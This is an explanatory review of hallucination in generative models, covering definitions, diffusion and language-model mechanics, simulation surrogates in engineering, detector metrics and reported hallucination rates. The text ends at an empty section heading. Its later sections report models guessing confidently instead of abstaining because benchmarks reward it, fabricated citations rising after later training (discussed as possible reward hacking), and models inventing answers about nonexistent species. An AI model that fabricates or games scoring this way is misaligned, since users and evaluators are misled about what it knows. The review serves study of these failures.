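# Hallucination in generative models: how it is detected, and why it is hard to check in physics and engineering

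## What do generative models produce, and how do they stand in for simulation?

A generative model is a machine learning system that learns a probability distribution from examples, such as sentences, photographs, weather maps or machine parts, and draws new samples from it. Chatbots and image generators are the familiar cases. Physicists and engineers use the same techniques to get results in seconds that a numerical simulation would take hours to compute. In all these uses, the model sometimes produces a hallucination, an output that looks plausible but is false or physically impossible (researchers dispute the exact definition).

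In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, the philosopher Rathkopf (2026) adds two conditions to the definition of a generative model. Its outputs must be complex, with many parts that have to fit together, and it must generalize beyond the exact items in its training data. The second condition distinguishes it from a database, which only returns stored examples. To make new items, a model has to fill in regions where training examples are sparse, and it can make errors there. Rathkopf observes that such models often learn local patterns better than long-range ones, so a generated weather map can look right at every spot and still violate a conservation law.

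*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) describes most models as drawing Gaussian noise and turning it into a data item with a learned transformation. Each output should look like a real item, and a large batch of outputs should show the same frequencies as the data. A model can meet the first condition and fail the second, for instance by producing only one valid kind of shape. Neither condition involves comparing a particular output with the world.

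### Tokens and noise

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, writes the probability of a whole answer A to a question Q as a product over its tokens: P(A | Q) = P(a₁ | Q) × P(a₂ | Q, a₁) × P(a₃ | Q, a₁, a₂), and so on to the last token. Suppose that after the words "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in" a model gives 1932 a probability of 0.7 and 1923 a probability of 0.3. On average, three runs in ten will then print the wrong year, in a sentence as fluent as the right one. The probabilities describe which tokens tend to follow the text so far, and a false statement can be a likely continuation.

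A diffusion model generates a whole item at once, starting from noise and removing it step by step. In training, noise z of known strength is added to a clean example x₀, giving x = a·x₀ + σ·z, and a neural network learns to remove it. In effect, the network learns the score function, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) describes the score as an arrow toward nearby regions where the noisy data are denser, and proves that it carries the same information as the best estimate of the clean example: score = (a × best estimate − x) / σ². For example, if the clean data contain only the values −1 and +1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a = 1, then for a noisy reading of 0.3 the best estimate of the clean value is 0.83. The score is positive, so the next step moves up toward +1. To generate something,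 the model begins with pure noise and takes many such steps, often hundreds, usually adding a little fresh noise at each. Flow matching, a closely related method, learns a velocity field and follows it without adding fresh noise. Because a diffusion model's network only approximates the true score, its samples only approximate the true distribution.

### What a full simulation does

Classical simulation starts from physical laws, where a generative model starts from examples. The laws of fluid flow, heat and elasticity take the form of partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's change in time to its variation in space. For a fluid of constant density these are the Navier–Stokes equations:

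ρ(∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + f  and  ∇·u = 0

Here u is velocity, p pressure, ρ density, μ viscosity and f any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The second is conservation of mass, so as much fluid leaves any small volume as enters it.

Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a real car or a real room, so engineers solve them approximately. *Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, 2025) describes the stages for computational fluid dynamics. The engineer describes the geometry, divides the space around it into cells (the grid, or mesh) and replaces the differential equations with algebraic relations between neighboring cells. Boundary conditions specify what happens at the edges, for example that air enters at 0.2 meters per second and is still at the walls. A flow that changes over time also needs a starting state.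 The solver then makes a rough guess for the velocity and pressure in every cell, computes how far mass and momentum are from balancing, and corrects the guess. It repeats this until the remaining imbalance, called the residual, is close to zero. Finite element analysis similarly approximates how solid parts behave under load, and density functional theory computes the behavior of electrons in molecules and materials.

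Turbulence is a large part of why flow simulation is slow. Eddies come in a vast range of sizes, and Ashton and his coauthors estimate that the computation needed to resolve all of them grows roughly as the cube of the Reynolds number, which measures how far inertia outweighs viscosity. Doubling that number multiplies the work by about eight, and for complex shapes at realistic values the calculation is beyond the largest supercomputers. Engineers therefore model part of the turbulence. The industrial standard, Reynolds-averaged simulation, computes only the mean flow. Large-eddy simulation resolves the big eddies and models the small ones, which takes orders of magnitude more computation. Even with these shortcuts, modern meshes have hundreds of millions or billions of cells, and some fine-grid simulations need millions of time steps. Repairing a defective geometry file by hand can also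 take weeks.

The choice of shortcut also affects what can serve as ground truth, the correct answer used to judge an output. Ashton and colleagues compare two widely used data sets on car aerodynamics that share an open-source car body. One uses time-dependent simulations with 160 million cells and static wheels; the other uses steady simulations with 23 million cells and rotating wheels. Their drag coefficients only partly overlap. A model trained on either set learns to reproduce that simulator's results, approximations included, so even a perfect copy of the simulator could be wrong about a car on a road.

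### Surrogates, field generators and design generators

A surrogate is a fast learned model that predicts what a full simulation would return. Engineers run the simulation many times, train a network on the results and query the network for new cases. The network typically returns a prediction in under a second, while the solver takes many hours. Particle physicists do the same for the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider. According to Diefenbacher and colleagues, the demand for simulation there will outgrow the available processors once the planned upgrade raises the collision rate.

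Many surrogates are deterministic rather than generative and return a single answer per input. If training minimizes the average squared error, that answer tends toward a smooth average of all the flows that would fit the input. A generative surrogate draws one of the possible flows and can be sampled again for another. *Conditional Flow Matching for Generation of 3D Multi-variable Instantaneous Urban Microclimate Fields* (2026) applies this to wind around buildings. The share of samples in which the wind at a given spot exceeds a comfort threshold estimates the probability of discomfort there. A planner therefore gets a map of probabilities, whereas the mean wind speed alone would give only pass or fail. The samples understate the most extreme winds, which is a weakness in a tool for studying gusts.

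That wind model is a field generator, meaning it outputs the physical state at every grid point. In *Drifting Models for Surrogate Flow Modeling*, Jung, Dörr and colleagues (2026) built a simpler one for the air in a square room, 1.5 meters on a side, with an inlet and an outlet on opposite walls. They ran 2,025 simulations, varying the positions of the openings, the inlet speed and the obstacle, and used the results to train models that output a map of air velocity on a 64 × 64 grid. Their diffusion model took 1.9 seconds per map, compared with 750 to 800 seconds of processor time for each simulation.

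A field generator outputs the flow itself, so one can insert its output directly into the equations. Jung and colleagues did this with the second Navier–Stokes equation, which requires the divergence ∇·u to be zero. The diffusion model's maps reproduced the main jet and the corner eddies, but their divergence was on average about eight times that of the reference maps.

A design generator outputs a shape, a structure or a set of parameters, but not how the design will behave. Kim, Kwon and Kang (2026), in *CAST*, trained a diffusion model on 211 designs for engine brackets. It generates two depth images, one seen from above and one from below, and filling the space between them gives a solid bracket. A solid made this way can't have a hidden recess that would trap a two-part mold along its opening direction, so the representation rules out one kind of faulty design. The images contain no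 forces or displacements to put into an equation, so Kim and colleagues had to run finite element analysis to find out how each bracket deforms under load. They used that analysis to adjust 200 generated brackets, over 60 iterations each, and reduced the compliance (how much a part gives under load) of 193 of them.

### How to judge a detector

A hallucination detector gives each output a score, with higher scores for more suspect outputs, and the user flags every output that scores above some threshold. The detection rate is the share of hallucinations that are flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every output has a detection rate of 100%.

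To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random hallucination gets a higher score than a random correct output. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that the AUROC also equals one minus the average false alarm rate when the threshold is set at the score of each hallucination in turn. If catching one hallucination means flagging 5% of the correct outputs, and catching another means flagging 25%, the average is 15% and the AUROC is 0.85. A detector can also score below 0.5. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests models that answer questions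 about medical images, the RadFlag method scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on five models, so on most of them it tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than hallucinations.

The AUROC does not depend on how common hallucinations are, so it is convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to how much work a detector will cause. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), for example, two experts checked 1,161 peer reviews of scientific papers and found 20 that made false or unsupported claims about the paper under review. People wrote these reviews, but the same arithmetic applies to machine output. Lin and colleagues then ran several detectors on them, including the open model Qwen3-32B, which they had trained for the task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which they only prompted.

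| | Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | Claude Opus 4.7, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reviews flagged | 20 | 17 |
| Bad reviews missed | 0 | 3 |
| Sound reviews flagged | 252 | 3 |
| Sound reviews passed | 889 | 1,138 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 85% |
| False alarm rate | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Share of flags that were right | 7% | 85% |

The trained detector caught all 20 bad reviews, but 252 of its 272 flags were wrong. With 20 bad reviews, each one caught or missed changes the detection rate by five points, so the gap between 100% and 85% is uncertain, but the difference in false alarms, 252 against 3, is clear.

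Precision, the last row of the table, depends on the share of bad outputs. It equals πD / (πD + (1 − π)F), where π is that share (1.7% here), D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate. If half the reviews had been bad, 82% of the trained detector's flags would have been right at the same two rates. Its precision was 87% on the synthetic test reviews, about half of which contained errors that Lin and colleagues had planted. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early tumors in the esophagus, also warns that when bad cases are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than a clinic can handle. The share of bad outputs varies enormously between uses. In the endoscopy benchmark, between 44% and 77% of the models' answers were hallucinations.

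Measuring these rates requires already knowing which outputs are bad. For the peer reviews, two experts had to check each one against the paper. Li and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare answers with reference answers that people had already collected. Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that a generative model has no built-in diagnostic for what it has failed to learn, and Rathkopf argues that scientists catch its errors using what they already know about the thing it represents. For a new flow map or a new bracket, the surest way to get that knowledge is often to run the slow simulation that the model was supposed to replace. So for any output, one has to ask who or what can tell that it is wrong, and how much work that takes.

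## What counts as a hallucination?

Definitions of hallucination differ in what an output is judged against: the user's input, the model's training data, or facts about the world. An output can agree with one of these and conflict with another.

### How the word changed its meaning

Computer vision researchers first used the term "hallucination" for something useful. Eric Mjolsness introduced it in a 1986 doctoral thesis, and in 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a "face hallucination" algorithm, which sharpened a coarse picture of a face by adding likely detail. The unfavorable sense came later, from machine translation. In 2017 researchers at Google used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In automatic summarization it meant a claim that the original document did not support. In both tasks the output was judged against the input, so a reader could find the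 error by comparing the two texts.

That comparison is often impossible with a chatbot, because users seldom supply a document containing the answer. The test for hallucination therefore changed from whether the output matched the input to whether it was true. Meta warned of hallucinations when it released the chatbot BlenderBot 2 in 2021, and defined them as "confident statements that are not true". News outlets took up the word after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense in 2023.

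Critics consider "hallucination" a misnomer. In medicine it means a perception without an external stimulus, and a language model does not perceive anything. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the term likens software to a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", which means filling a gap in memory with a coherent but false account. It better describes a model that completes a sentence whether or not its training data contained the fact, though it also comes from human psychology. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, propose "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without regard for truth. They argue that a model produces true and false sentences in the same way. Rathkopf agrees that "hallucination" invites a misleading comparison with perception, but suspects that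 insisting on a replacement would be futile.

### Wrong about the input, or wrong about the world

Two cases, an invented citation and a six-fingered hand, help to compare the definitions. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and withdrew it two days later. When asked for a paper on creating avatars, the model had cited a nonexistent paper by a real author in the field. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 5,000 photographs from a collection showing the hands of 190 people against a white background. Some of the generated hands had six to eight fingers, and others had too few.

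The oldest of the current distinctions, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, appears in a 2023 survey of text generation by Ji and colleagues. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates this with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. If the source names Jane Austen, the answer "Charles Dickens" is an intrinsic hallucination. If the model names Austen but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, and the source doesn't include that date, the addition is an extrinsic hallucination even if the date is correct. Counting true statements as hallucinations is reasonable for summaries, since a reader who wants a summary of a contract wants only what the contract contains.

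Neither test case fits well. The request to Galactica contained no bibliography, so the invented citation did not contradict it and was at most extrinsic, but a citation of a real and relevant paper would have been extrinsic too. If a diffusion model generates the hand from noise without a prompt, there is no input for the image to be unfaithful to.

Another 2023 survey, by Huang and colleagues, separates factuality from faithfulness. A factuality hallucination is output that contradicts known facts or is made up and can't be verified. A faithfulness hallucination is output that departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or that contradicts itself. Under this distinction, the invented citation is clearly a factual fabrication. The hand is still hard to classify, because a picture by itself is neither true nor false, and becomes false only if the viewer takes it for a photograph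 or a guide to human anatomy.

This scheme also makes the category very wide. Alansari and Luqman's examples of faithfulness hallucination include a model that answers 50 when asked for 5 + 5 × 5. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) take this approach to its limit. For every question q, they posit a set F(q) of acceptable answers and count any answer outside it as a hallucination. The definition is exact, but all the difficulty lies in deciding what F(q) contains. As they acknowledge, the definition applied literally counts a correct answer in different words as a hallucination. It also counts incomplete answers. If the question is when Joe Biden took office and whom he had defeated, a reply that gives only the correct date is a hallucination.

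Li and colleagues add a "procedural hallucination", an answer whose statements are all true although nothing in the training data supports them. Galactica's made-up reference would have been one if it had happened to match a real paper. The idea captures lucky guesses, but the formula is broader. It counts any true statement that no single training example supports, including a conclusion that combines two documents or a correct scientific prediction.

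### Outside the support of the data

Aithal and colleagues define hallucination for diffusion models without reference to facts or inputs. Let q(x) be the probability density of the real data at an output x. The hallucinations are the outputs at which this density is practically zero:

H = {x : q(x) ≤ ε}

Here ε is zero or a vanishingly small number. It must be above zero for distributions such as the bell curve, whose density never reaches zero. (Aithal and colleagues write < where Rathkopf, quoting them, writes ≤. Only ≤ works when ε = 0, because a density is never negative and the set defined by < would be empty.) In one of Aithal and colleagues' tests, the data form three narrow bell curves centered on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. At 1.5, halfway between two peaks, the density is about 10⁻²¹, compared with 2.7 at the top of a peak, so a sample there is a hallucination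 for any sensible ε.

Whether a six-fingered hand counts as a hallucination depends on what q describes. Aithal and colleagues formally define q as the real data distribution, but elsewhere they refer to the support of the training distribution. Some people are born with six fingers, so the density of such hands among all human hands is low but not zero. A collection of photographs of 190 people may well include no one with six fingers. Aithal and colleagues count every extra or missing finger as a hallucination, which fits the training photographs better than the full range of human hands.

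The definition works badly for the citation because no threshold on the probability of the text will separate real references from fake ones. A reference of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ whether or not the paper exists. A reference to a real paper with an odd title can easily be less probable than a fake one that combines a well-known author with familiar words.

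### Misrepresenting the target

Rathkopf wants a definition for scientific uses, and makes the phenomenon under study the standard. On his definition an output is a hallucination if it meets three conditions:

1. It misrepresents its target, according to the standard way of interpreting outputs of that kind.
2. The misrepresentation is non-strategic: an unintended artifact, and not a deliberate simplification.
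3. The misrepresentation comes from the model's generative activity, and not from its training data or its input.

His example for the first condition is a website of artificial cat pictures. People normally assume a photograph shows a particular animal at a particular place and time, and every picture on the site misrepresents if it is read that way. Someone who knows the pictures are artificial can still learn from them what cats look like. Similarly, if the viewer takes a generated hand for a photograph of someone's hand, it is as false with five fingers as with six. Only a viewer who reads the picture as a sample of human anatomy can single out the sixth finger as an error.

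The second condition excludes idealizations, such as a physicist's frictionless plane, which scientists introduce on purpose and allow for when they draw conclusions. It also excludes a six-fingered hand that an illustrator asked for. Alansari and Luqman similarly distinguish hallucination from creativity, which they describe as deliberate and goal-driven. For Rathkopf, an error need not fool anyone to be a hallucination. He compares a hallucination that a scientist has recognized to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

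The third condition departs furthest from the other definitions. Under it, a language model that repeats a false reference already circulating on the web has made an error but has not hallucinated. Alansari and Luqman, by contrast, list such "imitative falsehoods" among the causes of hallucination, as when a model credits the light bulb to Thomas Edison alone because so many texts do. The third condition is useful for surrogates because it separates errors inherited from the simulator from errors the network introduces. If a network reproduces its simulator's crude treatment of turbulence, an engineer would correct the error by improving the simulator. That would not help if the network had hallucinated an eddy absent from the simulation. The condition is hard to verify for a large language model, though, because someone would have to search trillions of words of training text for the source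 of a mistake.

| Standard | Invented citation | Six-fingered hand | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the input | Unclear, since a real citation would also go beyond the request | Not applicable without a prompt | The input |
| True of the world | Hallucination | Depends on how the viewer reads the picture | The facts |
| Within the support of the data | Unclear, since true and false references are both improbable | Hallucination relative to the training photographs | An estimate of the data distribution |
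| Represents its target (three conditions) | Hallucination, unless the model copied it | Hallucination if read as anatomy and nobody asked for it | Knowledge of the target and of the training data |

Physical outputs raise two further difficulties that neither test case shows. The first is that their numbers are never exactly right. A citation either exists or doesn't, but a map of air velocities on a 64 × 64 grid differs from the true flow at every point, and so does the reference simulation. Someone has to choose a tolerance, and a sensible one depends on the use. A 5% error in wind speed may not matter to a planner assessing pedestrian comfort, but it may matter a great deal to a turbine blade designer.

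The second concerns design generators. A generated flow field can misrepresent the flow it depicts, but a generated bracket is a proposal for a part that doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing for it to misrepresent. Rathkopf's definition applies to the bracket only if we read the output as a claim, for instance that a bracket of this shape will carry the required load. That reading is reasonable, since the engineer asked for a bracket that works.

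### Would the support definition discard discoveries?

Rathkopf objects to the support definition mainly because it would class discoveries as errors. Scientists use generative models to find structures that are not in their data. A sample that lies between the known groups has low density whether it is a mistake or a new kind of molecule. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has designed working proteins unlike any in nature. A filter that removed everything improbable under the distribution of natural proteins would have removed such designs.

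This objection builds on a 1988 argument by the philosophers of science James Bogen and James Woodward. They argued that data are evidence for phenomena, that instruments and experimental choices shape the data, and that a theory has to be right about the phenomenon. Rathkopf applies this to generative models, arguing that an output can statistically resemble the training data without representing anything correctly.

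A defender of the support definition can point out that the formula refers to the distribution of real data. A protein that really folds, or a flow that really occurs, has some probability in that distribution, so a genuine discovery is not a hallucination. A better defense is that one can estimate support even when the truth is unknown. If nobody has simulated an airflow, there is no correct answer to compare with, but an engineer can still measure how far the generated map lies from the training maps.

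These replies can't be combined, because they rely on different distributions. A definition based on the real distribution doesn't count discoveries as hallucinations, but nobody knows that distribution at the frontier of research. The training distribution can be measured, but Rathkopf's objection holds for a definition based on it. The experiments by Aithal and colleagues illustrate the problem. In most of them, the researchers knew the real distribution because they had constructed it. For the hands, they had to label 130 generated images themselves, using common knowledge of hands to look for missing or extra fingers.

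The support definition also misses false outputs that resemble the training data. Rathkopf mentions medical image generators that have drawn a fracture-like line across an unbroken bone. Many real X-rays show fractures, so the image may be quite probable and still be false of this patient. Images reconstructed from measurements therefore need a definition tied to the particular object. Similarly, an airflow map can look ordinary but belong to a different inlet speed from the one the engineer specified. Distance from the data is therefore better as a warning than as a definition. It indicates that the model was trained on few similar examples, so the output should be among the first to check by simulation.

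### Can better training remove hallucinations?

Rathkopf argues that it can't, at least for models that generate whole structures at once, as diffusion models do. He gives two arguments.

A generative model has to go beyond its training examples, so some of its outputs will fall in regions that the data hardly constrain, and some of those will be wrong. For example, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, since each position can hold any of 20, and no training set could contain enough information to specify which parts of a space that large correspond to real possibilities.

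The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the size of the space alone. A small sample can be enough if the phenomenon has a compact rule and the model learns it. Two points determine a straight line, which then gives the right answer for infinitely many inputs. The Navier–Stokes equations fit on one line and govern an unlimited number of flows. The argument does show that the data can't guarantee that the model learns the right rule, because many different rules fit the same examples. Errors are therefore likely wherever the regularities are complicated or the model is poorly suited to them. But the argument doesn't give an error rate or support Rathkopf's further claim that even massive increases in training data wouldn't solve the problem.

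His second argument is geometric. Real data tend to lie on thin surfaces within a much larger space of possible outputs. Often there are several separate surfaces, such as one for five-fingered hands and one for six-fingered hands, with nothing in between. A neural network learns a smooth approximation of the data, so some of its outputs fall in the gaps.

For many models, part of this can be proved. Suppose the network's output is a continuous function of the random noise, and sometimes lands in one valid region and sometimes in another. As the noise changes gradually from a value that gives one kind of output to a value that gives the other, the output has to cross the gap between the regions, because a continuous function can't jump. Nearby noise values also land in the gap, so the probability of an invalid output is greater than zero, though it can be arbitrarily small. Aithal and colleagues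 observed such in-between samples and called the effect mode interpolation. They found fewer of them when they used more training data or more sampling steps, or moved the groups of data further apart. They found none when they replaced the network with the exact score function, so the errors came from imperfect learning, which researchers can reduce. The continuity argument doesn't apply as it stands where the valid outputs form a single connected family, as they do when an airflow changes smoothly with the speed at the inlet.

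Both arguments support the modest claim that nobody should expect an error rate of exactly zero. An engineer needs to know whether the rate is one in ten or one in ten million, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

Arguments about language models have the same limit, and some are weaker. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can learn every computable function, so every model must be wrong on some inputs. They also invoke Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which show that no general method can answer certain kinds of questions. But a model could decline to answer those questions, and they don't include simple factual ones such as the date of Biden's inauguration. Li and colleagues' own proof that a model can't always recognize a user's intent assumes, without proof, that this task is equivalent to deciding whether an arbitrary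 program accepts an input.

### What the surveys cover

Surveys of hallucination research deal almost entirely with language. Ji and colleagues reviewed text generation task by task, including summarization, dialogue and translation, and described the metrics and remedies for each. Huang and colleagues sorted causes by whether they arise in the data, in training or in inference (when a finished model produces answers), and linked detection and correction methods to those causes. Later surveys mostly refine these two schemes.

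In July 2025, Li and colleagues separated the mathematical causes of hallucination from the empirical ones. The empirical causes include outdated or contaminated training data, overconfidence after fine-tuning, neglect of the early parts of long texts, and word-by-word generation without a plan for the whole answer. They sort detection methods by how much access researchers have to the model. Researchers can inspect internal activations and token probabilities in a white-box model. They see only the output of a black-box model, so they compare repeated answers, ask the model how confident it is, or use a second model. Li and colleagues stress that hallucinations differ between fields, and take their examples from medicine, law, finance and education.

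Alansari and Luqman, in October 2025, divided the causes among six stages of development: data collection, architecture, pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference. Including evaluation is sensible, since common metrics reward overlap of words with a reference text and can let a fluent falsehood through. They sort detectors into five families by the evidence each one uses:

- Retrieval methods compare the answer with outside documents.
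- Uncertainty methods look for low confidence in the model's own probabilities.
- Embedding methods turn texts into vectors and measure how far the answer lies from its source.
- Learning methods train a classifier on examples of true and false answers.
- Self-consistency methods ask repeatedly and look for disagreement.

This scheme is the most useful for choosing a method because it shows what each detector requires and therefore when it will fail. For example, uncertainty methods miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. Alansari and Luqman discuss medicine, finance and law as critical domains.

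The most recent survey, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, August 2026), is the least complete. Lamba and colleagues started with 157 articles from 2020 to 2025 and kept 30. They dropped 58 because the full text was unavailable, more than the 42 they read in full. They return to the division into data, training and inference for both causes and detection, but it works poorly for detection. Comparing an answer with Wikipedia appears under data as "grounded fact-checking" and again under inference as "cross-reference testing". They also list removing duplicates from the training set as a detection method, although it can't identify false answers. Their table of earlier work should also be read with caution, because it lists none of ten previous surveys as covering detection, whereas Li and colleagues list several of the ten as doing so, including those by Tonmoy and colleagues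 and by Zhang and colleagues.

The surveys also disagree about whether randomness in choosing tokens causes hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman write that choosing the most probable token minimizes the risk and that randomness raises it. Lamba and colleagues list low randomness as a cause. Both can be right, because reducing randomness makes the model choose its favored token more often, whether or not that token is correct. The usual control is a temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose again that a model gives the correct year for the Sydney Harbour Bridge a probability of 0.7 and a wrong year 0.3. At T = 0.5, the chance of the wrong year falls from 30% to 16%. If the model instead gives the wrong year 0.7 and the correct year 0.3, the same setting raises the chance of error from 70% to 84%.

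The surveys say little about physical and engineering outputs. Lamba and colleagues name scientific research as a field where false answers can have serious consequences, but they do not discuss flow fields, molecules or machine parts, and the benchmarks they rate are text tasks such as question answering, summarization and dialogue. Some types of detection could in principle carry over. An engineer can sample a flow model several times and compare the results, or train a classifier on good and bad fields. Retrieval carries over least well because it depends on somebody having already written down the correct answer, and no such record exists for the airflow in a room that has not been built.

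## How are hallucinations detected in text?

Some detectors compare an answer with outside evidence. Most others look for signs that the model was guessing, so it helps to know why language models guess.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They attribute such answers to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, and to the tests developers later use to judge it.

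The argument about pretraining extends a bound from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It relates writing true statements to the easier task of recognizing them. Divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and make a test in which half the items are real valid texts and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

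error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it classifies wrongly. δ is the gap between the shares of real texts and of the model's own texts that are above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

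The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If an error is classified as valid, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its 1/(2|E|) share of the test, which explains the factor of 2. If a valid text is classified as an error, the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. When δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability on texts below this cutoff as the real data do. The valid texts among them account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest falls on errors.

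A model will therefore make errors wherever nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. For facts without a pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. The exact bound is lower because it includes corrections, which shrink as the data grow. Before subtracting δ, the bound for birthdays is about 8% with a million training examples and 19% with a billion.

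This explains only some hallucinations. Authors and publishers repeat references to published work in many places, so few references should appear just once, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store titles. The bound also applies only to pretrained models that match the statistics of their data. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

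Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining. An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 preprint). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

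The final version of the work appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It includes a test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but still far too rarely. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

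*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) replies that a model that abstains still fails at the task, because its internal model of the world remains incomplete. That is right, but a user can deal with an admitted gap more easily than an invented fact. Training models to respect a confidence threshold may also be harder than writing one into a test. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues produced models that behaved much the same whatever threshold the prompt stated. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users seldom state a threshold.

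The best evidence so far on whether incentives cause fabrication is mixed. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some only pretrained and some with later training. Later training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in these models than in the pretrained ones. But Naboulsi had predicted that later training would have the largest effect where fabrication was most tempting, and it didn't. The results also don't show that rewards for well-sourced answers are to blame, because a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply more references when asked.

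### How often current models guess wrongly

Published hallucination rates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% in November 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

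arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains that the rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of those it failed to answer correctly. If a model gets half the questions right, a rate of 4.2% means it answered 2.1% of all questions wrongly. The same post lists rates from June 2026: 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The November figure is for version 1.1 of the benchmark, so the comparison is rough, but the differences are too large for the change of version alone to explain.

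A model can know a great deal and still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on these questions. Accuracy doesn't show whether a model declined the remaining questions or got them wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's.

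Asking a model about things that don't exist isolates its tendency to guess. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, had to classify 200 invented microbe species. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species, but the models made up a classification in 34% of cases, with individual rates ranging from 0.5% to 92%. The small model GPT-5-nano did best, ahead of the full GPT-5. A model that always answered "NA" would have scored perfectly, so the test doesn't measure how useful a model is on real species.

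### Looking claims up

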